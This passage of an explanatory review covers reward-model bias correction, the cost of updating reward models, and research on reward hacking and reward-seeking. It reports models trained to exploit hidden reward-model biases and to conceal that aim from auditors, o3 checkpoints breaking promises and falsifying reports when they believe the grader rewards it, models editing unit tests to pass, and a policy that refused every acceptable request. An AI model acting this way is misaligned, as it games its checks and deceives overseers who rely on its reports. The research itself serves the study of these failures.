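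Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction on answers selected by best-of-64, which counts as a test on new answers under the later paper's standard. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on math problems rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and a win rate that adjusts for length improved for four of the five reward models. But they did not report whether the selected answers were more confident or more sycophantic, and they trained no policy with the corrected scores, so the tests cannot rule out that another bias grew. In their later review, Lamparth and Fein apply the same standard to this method and list it among the five methods with a drop in quality, because the remaining reward model did worse.

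### BiasReducer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, correct several features at once and choose which ones to correct for each new dataset. They consider seven: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. A sparse autoencoder learns to detect each feature from measurements of real answers and, for most features, from rewrites that deliberately add or remove it. The method then changes only w, the weights of the reward model's last layer:

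w′ = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C) · C,

where C is the direction in which the model's internal state changes along with the feature. At λ = 1, the score no longer has a linear relationship with the detected feature. For each feature, the method picks the λ that changes the scores most without costing more than 2 points of accuracy on ordinary preference data. On a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and by how much each correction would change the scores. It then combines up to four corrections, without needing any new preference labels.

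Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on RM-Bench-Hard, from 67.0 to 73.9 percent on JudgeBiasBench and from 32.8 to 50.8 percent on Arena-StyleConflict. The last gain is the largest but the hardest to interpret, because Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict only from pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 percent, so accuracy on this benchmark cannot distinguish a repaired reward model from one biased toward short answers. The 2-point limit on lost accuracy offers some protection against that bias.

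The training test is better evidence. The researchers trained two policies with GRPO, one using the original 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and the other using the corrected version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of their answers to 100 new prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Policy and reward | Quality | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
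| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, corrected reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Correcting the reward made both policies' answers shorter without making them measurably worse. The differences in sycophancy are only a few answers per hundred, and the paper gives no margins of error.

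This test comes closer to meeting the standard than the tests of the probes did. It uses starting models from two families, trains each with both rewards, and reports quality together with several other features. However, the quality ratings come from an LLM judge rather than from questions with known answers, such as those in TriviaQA, where the length penalty caused harm. The judge was also instructed to mark unsupported confidence in every answer, but the paper does not report those results.

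## The cost of keeping a reward model up to date

A reward model that passes every test today can still misjudge next month's answers, because training changes what the policy writes, users ask new kinds of questions, and developers revise the rules on what a model may say. Companies have published different ways of dealing with this problem. Meta kept collecting labels for Llama 2, OpenAI replaced many of its safety labels with written rules, and DeepSeek did most of R1's training without learned rewards.

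### Why more old labels do not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that training against a fixed reward model may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels, because the labels are for answers from an earlier policy. The paper assumes that the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Such a model learns the approximation that best fits the answers it has seen, which may fit other answers poorly.

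Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length L in words and equals 10 − ((L − 200) / 50)², so the ideal answer has 200 words. The reward model can only learn a straight line, and the starting policy writes answers with lengths spread evenly around 100 words. However many of these answers are labeled, the best-fitting line rises by 0.08 points per word. If training then lengthens the answers to 300 words, the old line predicts a gain of 16 points, although a 300-word answer is worth 6 points, the same as a 100-word one. A line fitted to the new answers would fall by 0.08 points per word, and training on it would move the policy back toward 200 words.

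### Llama 2's weekly labels

Llama 2 is Meta's family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when it has not been trained on the current policy's answers. Before each new round of tuning, Meta therefore had annotators compare answers from the latest versions. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Over this period, it trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF.

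*Llama 2* reports that reward model accuracy rose as the data accumulated and had not leveled off by the end, but it shows this only in a chart, without figures for each batch. Every batch added both more labels and more recent answers, so the trend does not separate their effects.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. On held-out pairs of their own kind, their final accuracies were only 63.2 and 64.5 percent, respectively. Close pairs caused much of the difficulty. The helpfulness model was right on 80.7 percent of pairs where annotators called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7 percent of pairs they called nearly equal or were unsure about. The share of close pairs grew over the 14 batches because better models produce good answers that are hard to tell apart. Later labels were therefore harder to make and less reliable, even though Meta needed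 them most.

The weekly labeling could also reveal a decline at no extra cost, because annotators compared each new version with the previous one. Meta also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on public data, and the scores had not diverged from those of its own reward model. Meta suspected that the repeated updates had helped, but did not test this.

Repeated rounds of training can introduce new faults. Meta trained the third version of its model only on the second version's best answers, and that version became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best answers from all earlier rounds fixed the problem.

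### Replacing safety labels with written rules

Labels also go out of date when the rules change. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favored replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which does not help users in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means relabeling. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, instead broke OpenAI's instructions into true-or-false statements called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology". A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. The total reward is

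R_total = R_model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where R_model is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is a weight. A few of the φ values combine several propositions, for example into the probability that an answer is ideal.

To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that the model should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. The rules determine which answer in a pair is better, so nobody has to label the pairs. For a better answer a and a worse answer b, the loss is

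max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)).

It reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. The following scores are invented.

| | Helpfulness score | Apologizes (weight +1) | Judges the user (weight −1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.8 |

With both weights at zero, the judgmental refusal scores higher than the polite one and the loss is 1.4. With the weights in the table, the polite refusal scores 1.1 higher and the loss is zero. The real system had 18 to 23 weights for each type of response, and fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labeled only 518 answers by hand, which they used to improve the grader's prompts. When a rule changes, developers can edit the propositions and refit the weights, but they still have to retrain the policy.

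In the main test, researchers on the team rated answers without knowing which model had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

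The model trained with rules scored 97.1, while the model trained on human labels scored 91.7 because it refused about 15 percent of acceptable requests. The human-label model was also the safest, so a developer who cares more about unsafe content than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer it. The helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, also outscored the human-label model, suggesting that these prompts were not very demanding. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found no forbidden content in 69.3 percent of the helpfulness-only model's answers, 96.0 percent of the rule-trained model's and 99.8 percent of the human-label model's.

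The team had to fix the human labels before this comparison because the first policy trained on them refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the acceptable prompts had a refusal among their low-rated answers, so the reward model had seen too few examples of wrongful refusals. Safety labels made up about 1 percent of its training data, and the team discovered the imbalance only after a full reinforcement learning run.

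Mu and colleagues also added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. The resulting policy was safer and refused 10 percent fewer acceptable requests, so rules can both replace new labels and patch an old reward model.

The method depends on a capable grader. The smallest model tested judged 44 percent of the propositions correctly, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 94 percent correctly. Cheap graders are also easier to exploit, as the rubric experiments showed. Mu and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as essay writing, where quality is hard to break down into propositions.

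### DeepSeek's 400 steps

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic, using programs to check the final answers and the format. It did not use neural reward models on these tasks because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), policies exploit them in large-scale training, and retraining them takes substantial computing resources and complicates the pipeline. With rule-based rewards alone, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

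For general questions, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek trained the final R1 model with two reward models. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. It trained the safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe.

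An appendix includes a chart of a run in which the helpfulness reward tended upward while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declined. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking. That explanation is plausible, but the reward model scored helpfulness on general questions, so the policy may also have been losing programming skill that this reward did not help preserve. In either case, the decline could not be detected from the reward alone.

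DeepSeek limited how long the policy trained against the reward models by using preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. During this stage, R1's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. Rule-based rewards were also active, so these gains cannot be attributed to preference rewards alone. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge, but human voters also placed R1 joint first in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking in January 2025.

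The limit reduces the damage from an outdated reward model without updating it, but also restricts how much the policy can learn from preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* describes scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem.

### What an update costs

A complete update requires new labels, a new reward model, another policy training run and another round of tests. The table gives recent published figures for some of these costs.

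| Cost | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | $0.10 to $0.70 per pair | *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025 |
| Human label | $1 to more than $10 | Lambert, 2026 |
| AI label | Less than one cent | Lambert, 2026 |
| Policy training | $82,000, at $2 per GPU-hour | *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 |
| Stronger judge | About 20 times the price of GPT-4o-mini | *Rubric Dropout*, 2026 |
| Training time | About 80 hours on 512 GPUs | *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 |

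The $82,000 excludes the base model and the $202,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero. Human labels can cost more than the training. At $1 to $10 each, labels for DeepSeek's 66,000 helpfulness pairs would have cost $66,000 to $660,000, and labels for Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost $1.4 million to $14 million. AI labels cost less than a cent each, so labeling all of Llama 2's comparisons with AI would cost under $14,000.

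The computation a judge model needs grows with the number of answers and the number of questions about each one. If DeepSeek's 400 steps used the same batch size as its earlier stage, the policy wrote about 205,000 answers. A scalar reward model needs one forward pass to score each answer. OpenAI's rules require judging roughly 13 to 18 propositions per answer, which would mean 2.7 to 3.7 million judgments for the same run.

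Human re-evaluation is expensive as well. To compare Llama 2 with ChatGPT, Meta used about 4,000 prompts with three raters each, or about 12,000 judgments. At $1 to $10 per judgment, repeating that test would cost $12,000 to $120,000. Liu and colleagues also recommend continuous checks, including tracking the distribution of scores and looking for high-reward answers that fail independent tests. They advise developers to keep versioned records of rubrics, judge prompts and score thresholds, because changing any of these changes the reward.

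Labeling usually causes the longest delay. Collecting Llama 2's labels took 14 weeks, whereas a PPO run on the 70-billion-parameter model took 18 to 37 hours, based on the reported 330 seconds per iteration.

### Updating the reward model during training

Frequent updates make better use of each label but can require much more computing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compared several update schedules using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The offline method collected all labels on the starting policy's answers. The periodic method collected 25,600 labels at a time on the latest policy's answers, then retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch on all the data so far. The online method adjusted both models after every 64 labels.

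Retraining a reward model from scratch takes more compute each round because every round repeats the training on earlier data. If k rounds each add the same amount of data, training processes (k + 1)/2 times as much data in total as a single run on the full dataset, which is 4.5 times as much for 8 rounds and 40.5 times as much for 80. Online updates avoid this repetition.

Both the periodic and the online method beat the offline one with the same number of labels. The best version of the online method also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair people would prefer. The method then requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a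 million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

A larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and scored the final policies. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn that model's preferences, but it cannot detect errors in them. The simulated labeler also returns labels immediately. With human annotators, training would have to pause more than 300 times to collect 20,000 labels in batches of 64.

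Online updates can also destabilize training. Earlier online methods improved at first and then declined sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented the decline by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that, in a different setup, naive updates drove a reward model's accuracy toward chance and left the policy worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. In a separate test, balancing the updates raised a small policy's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.4 to 16.7.

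Several newer methods try to keep the reward model up to date with less computation or without outside labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model, which adds little computation. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) keeps improving the reward model on the policy's new answers without outside labels. The reward model can adapt to those answers, but it gets no new information about what people want, so its scores would not reflect a change in the rules. Generative reward models also have to keep up with changes during training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a second model to score a judge's written critiques, and updates the second model at every iteration because the critiques change.

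### Human checks on 40 million pairs

Developers can also reuse existing labels if they can find the bad ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In each of eight rounds, the developers trained a reward model, found the human-verified pairs it got wrong, and searched the unchecked data for similar pairs. Language models labeled the similar pairs, using related human-verified pairs as examples. After these rounds, reward models and language models filtered the remaining data without further human work.

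This process directs human effort toward the reward model's weak points. In a test of the first round, filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-verified examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over language models alone. The score also depended on the annotators' tools. It rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had written guidelines for each pair, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other AI tools.

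At the project's reported prices, verifying its nearly 500,000 pairs by hand would cost at most $350,000. Human labor can therefore support a much larger dataset at moderate cost. The developers did not get satisfactory results from fully automatic curation, but they had not been able to try the latest reasoning models at scale, and stronger judges might need less human help.

Curation improves the labels on the public pairs but doesn't update the answers, which came from other models and may differ from what a new policy writes. The project's 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model scored highest among open models on all seven benchmarks, yet it could still give gibberish a high score.

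### Why known errors stay in place

Most of the cost of updating a reward model is the same whether the update fixes one error or twenty. Suppose a full update costs $500,000 and a known quirk does $20,000 worth of harm a month. An update that fixed only that quirk would take 25 months to pay for itself, so it makes sense for the developer to wait for the next planned release. In the meantime, the policy still produces the quirk, and its answers may enter the training data for later models. GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins partly because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

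Waiting also means that several corrections arrive together, as in the GPT-4o update, which makes it harder to tell what each one did.

High costs also encourage partial fixes. A developer can add an instruction to the system prompt, subtract a length penalty from the reward or stop training early, all without collecting new labels. These measures may be worthwhile, but they leave the error in the reward model, and a penalty can move the problem to another feature, as the length experiment showed. Rules like OpenAI's reduce this incentive most for errors that someone can describe in a sentence, and much less for those nobody can describe, such as a vague preference for answers that only sound expert.

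### Training without a reward model

DPO avoids the cost of running a separate reward model, but it still depends on preference labels, which can also become outdated. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that results depend on how far the training answers are from what the model itself would write, so it tested every method with six arrangements of the data. In four of them, the starting model wrote new answers and the reward model ArmoRM helped choose the preferred ones, so labeling still relied partly on a learned reward model.

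Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from labels. This did somewhat better than offline training with a reward model but worse than their online method. One likely reason the online method did better is that its reward model can score answers nobody has labeled. For every 64 labels, the method trains the policy on up to 256 pairs of answers, most ranked only by the reward model. This saves labels but gives the reward model's errors more influence.

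Checkable rewards replace the learned preference model with a program, such as one that verifies a sum, which does not become outdated when the policy's style changes. The program can still be wrong, as the rule-based mathematics checkers were, and it scores only what it tests. R1-Zero solved difficult problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

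R1-Zero also scored only 53.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 92.3 for the finished R1. R1's training also included supervised examples, more reinforcement learning and the 400 steps with preference rewards, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward models alone. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek still used human-annotated examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

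## Models that learn to please their grader

In the cases so far, a policy learned particular habits from a flawed reward, such as flattery or mentioning goblins. A policy might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that. It could then exploit grader errors that it never encountered in training.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is behavior that exploits a grader's errors, whereas reward-seeking is a way of choosing actions based on what the model believes its grader rewards. A "belief" here is information in the model that affects its answers.

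Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. The policy that answered "Thought Process:" to nearly every question was reward hacking, but it may have learned only that one trick, without any internal representation of a judge. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as it expects good behavior to score well. A change in a model's beliefs about grading can help show whether it is a reward-seeker. Suppose a model that often mentions goblins learns from a news article that graders now penalize this. If the mentions are only a habit, they will probably continue until further training removes them, whereas a reward-seeker would stop once it learned of the penalty.

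Reward errors could favor a policy that seeks reward over one that does what the developers want. Suppose the reward matches the developers' intentions on 950 of 1,000 prompts. Both policies get the same reward on those prompts, but the reward-seeking policy gets more on the other 50. A policy could get just as much by learning a separate bad habit for each of the 50 prompts, but a general rule of doing what the grader rewards also works on errors that have not come up yet. Even a perfect reward would not rule out reward-seeking, because the two policies would then get the same reward on every prompt.

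### Fifty-two invented biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an experiment on whether a model that learns to exploit some of its reward model's known errors will go on to exploit the others. The researchers invented 52 biases for the experiment.

Researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 AI-written documents about a fictional Oxford study that had found biases in reward models across the industry. According to the documents, reward models favor recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong, and penalize health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The documents stressed that users do not share these preferences. On multiple-choice questions about the study, the trained model gave the correct answer an average probability of 90 percent, compared with 42 percent for the original model.

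The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other five. The model first learned to imitate about 74,000 answers, more than half of which exploited at least one of the 47. It then went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded each answer for every one of the 47 biases it exploited. The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when the topic allowed it.

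| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's rates are above zero because ordinary answers sometimes have these features, as when a recipe calls for chocolate. Use of the held-out biases rose even more than use of the trained ones. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), argues that nothing links the 52 behaviors except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly.

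A control run supports this explanation, since the same training without the documents raised the held-out rate only from 17 to 20 percent. Marks and colleagues also found that a few of the imitation examples mistakenly included held-out biases, so they trained another version without the imitation stage, and its use of the held-out biases still rose. Reinforcement learning could have trained some held-out behaviors directly, however, by rewarding answers in which they appeared alongside trained ones.

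The researchers deliberately trained this aim into the model. The imitation examples came from a model instructed to maximize its reward model's score, and the reward in the last stage came from a language model that checked answers for the 47 biases. The researchers did not use real reward models because these penalize answers that exploit the invented biases. The experiment therefore shows that a general tendency can form when a model has read about its grader's errors and is rewarded for exploiting some of them, but not that ordinary preference training produces one.

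### Four teams search for the aim

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its aim. Before reinforcement learning, it discussed reward model biases in 39 percent of its replies to questions designed to expose them, and in 3 percent afterward. The researchers then asked four teams, who knew nothing about the training, to find out what was wrong with the model.

| Team | Access | Found the aim | Researcher-hours |
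|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Same, but without sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the documents about the invented study, which made up 0.01 percent of the pretraining data they received. The fastest researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which sparse autoencoder features activated. One of these features responded to text about reward model biases. Searching the data for passages similar in meaning to that sentence would have worked equally well.

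Team 4 identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviors. Without the data, it could not rule out that the developers had trained each behavior directly. This is discouraging for outside auditors, who often have no more access than Team 4 had.

Such an audit would probably be harder on a real model than the other three teams' success suggests, because a real model's training data is unlikely to include documents that explain its aim. Even with the same access as the first two teams, a researcher who tried out the game beforehand on a prototype had not found the aim after nine hours.

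### A replication with a narrower result

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents, but replaced the later stages with DPO on pairs in which one answer exploited more of the biases than the other. Use of the held-out biases rose again.

The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers instead of using DPO, it used the held-out biases less than it had after reading the documents. They suspect that their filter left in some answers that lacked a held-out bias where one could have appeared, and that the model learned to omit it too. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so a feature missing from both has little effect.

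Both groups also tested biases that the model had never read about in training. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor something, such as unnecessary blocks of code. The model then answered a question about a different article. In the control prompts, the article attributed the same preference to someone else, such as mathematicians. The researchers measured how much more a preference influenced the answer when it was attributed to reward models. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over the Claude model's training. In the Llama model it was small, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The Llama model had learned to use the rest of a list of biases it already knew, which is a narrower tendency than adopting any preference attributed to a reward model.

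Concealment was stronger in the replication. After the Llama model was trained to hide its aim, it almost never admitted that aim to an automated questioner, even one that already knew what it was.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

To find out whether ordinary training produces reward-seeking, researchers need a test that works on models that haven't been deliberately given an aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, proposes such a test.

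The simplest way to detect reward-seeking would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary, describes a case where this worked. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4. But capable models often recognize such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote code in the style the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, as Marks and colleagues had done.

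Changing only the model's belief about the grader is not enough, because a model that learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, may infer that users like them too and write them to be helpful. Similar inferences spoiled early trials. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to use comprehensions.

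The researchers' solution was to set the grader against someone else. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader favors them) − (rate when the users favor them).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. If the model followed the users, the gap would be negative. If it had only a general tendency to use comprehensions, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero.

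The other parties were OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, and a fictional EU law, which served as a control. Besides comprehensions, the tests covered quotation marks and error handling, which also have no correct choice. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behavior to copy.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already favored the grader.

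### Following the grader more as training continues

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of party pair, style choice and direction. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

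That comparison makes some other explanations less likely. For example, if later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown. The trend was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The evidence comes from a single training run.

Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, give more direct evidence that exploitable rewards matter. Both were rewarded for passing unit tests and learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The table shows the average gap, in the grader's favor, in their use of comprehensions on short Python tasks.

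| Base model | Before this training | After learning to cheat on tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and a preference for loops is unrelated to editing tests, so the training affected more than the use of that trick. But Højmark and colleagues compared these models with their unmodified starting points, not with models trained for equally long on tests that could not be cheated. Since the o3 gap also grew with training, some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than the flaw in the reward.

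### Promises that depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues next tested honesty instead of style. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor first makes it promise never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other copy, the two preferences were swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each rate based on about 300 trials.

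| What the documents say | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

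The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest, despite the 87 percent rate afterward. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and broke it.

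### What a passed test can mean

The late checkpoint was fairly honest when it held one belief about the grader and dishonest when it held the opposite belief. A developer who saw only the 9 percent might conclude that it was fairly honest in general.

Keeping a promise is much stronger evidence that a model is honest when the model believes that honesty will lower its reward. Suppose an honest model keeps its promise 95 percent of the time whatever it believes. Suppose also that a reward-seeker behaves like the late checkpoint, keeping its promise 91 percent of the time when it believes that the grader rewards honesty and 13 percent of the time when it believes that the grader rewards finishing the task. One kept promise then multiplies the odds that the model is honest by 0.95 / 0.91, or 1.04, in the first case and by 0.95 / 0.13, or 7.3, in the second.

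Penalizing a reward-seeking model for lying during training may teach it only that this grader penalizes lies. Steven Adler warns of one form of this, in which models stop flattering users only when the flattery would be obvious. Højmark and colleagues expect training with such penalties to generalize poorly to situations without supervision, but they did not test this.

Developers have begun to look for signs of this in the models they release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, and cautions that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. Checking written reasoning can also miss the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the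 prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

A model can be aware of a grader without obeying it. A comment on the forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes Anthropic's tests of its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Suppressing the models' internal representation of being graded made some rewarded behaviors less common, mainly habits of style and presentation. Anthropic saw no severe increase in misbehavior. This is some evidence against assuming that released models depend on the grader as heavily as the late o3 checkpoint did.

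### From these graders to preference-trained reward models

Neither experiment trained a policy against an ordinary preference-trained reward model. Anthropic's experiment simulated one with invented faults. The grader in the Apollo and OpenAI documents was an automated code grader, and Redwood's models learned from unit tests. In coding tasks, a model can often see or guess the tests, which gives it clear clues about what earns reward. The preferences of a reward model for conversation are harder to guess, and even its developers may not know them. A model could still learn some of them from published studies of real reward models, which can enter its training data as the invented Oxford study did.

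It is also uncertain how much safety training would change the o3 result. The same forum commenter suggests that it would give the developer's wishes more weight, but notes that gpt-oss-120b still tended to favor the grader after safety training. Højmark and colleagues chose checkpoints without safety training to isolate the effect of capability training, so their figures do not describe the public version of o3.

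One weakness of the measurement is that the extra training used to make each copy may have changed more than the intended belief. If the documents made one party more convincing than another, that would distort the size of a gap, though not its growth between checkpoints trained on the same documents. A gap near zero is ambiguous, because the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task. More capable models may also detect that the documents are false.

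Even a large gap does not show why a model follows its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to a desire for reward are at least as plausible. The model may want approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. The second possibility is more worrying, because such a model would have no reason to behave well once graders lost their power over it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a forum post from the same project, acknowledges that all the results fit both explanations. It proposes to distinguish them by instead changing the model's belief about whether graders can affect its ability to reach its long-term goal.
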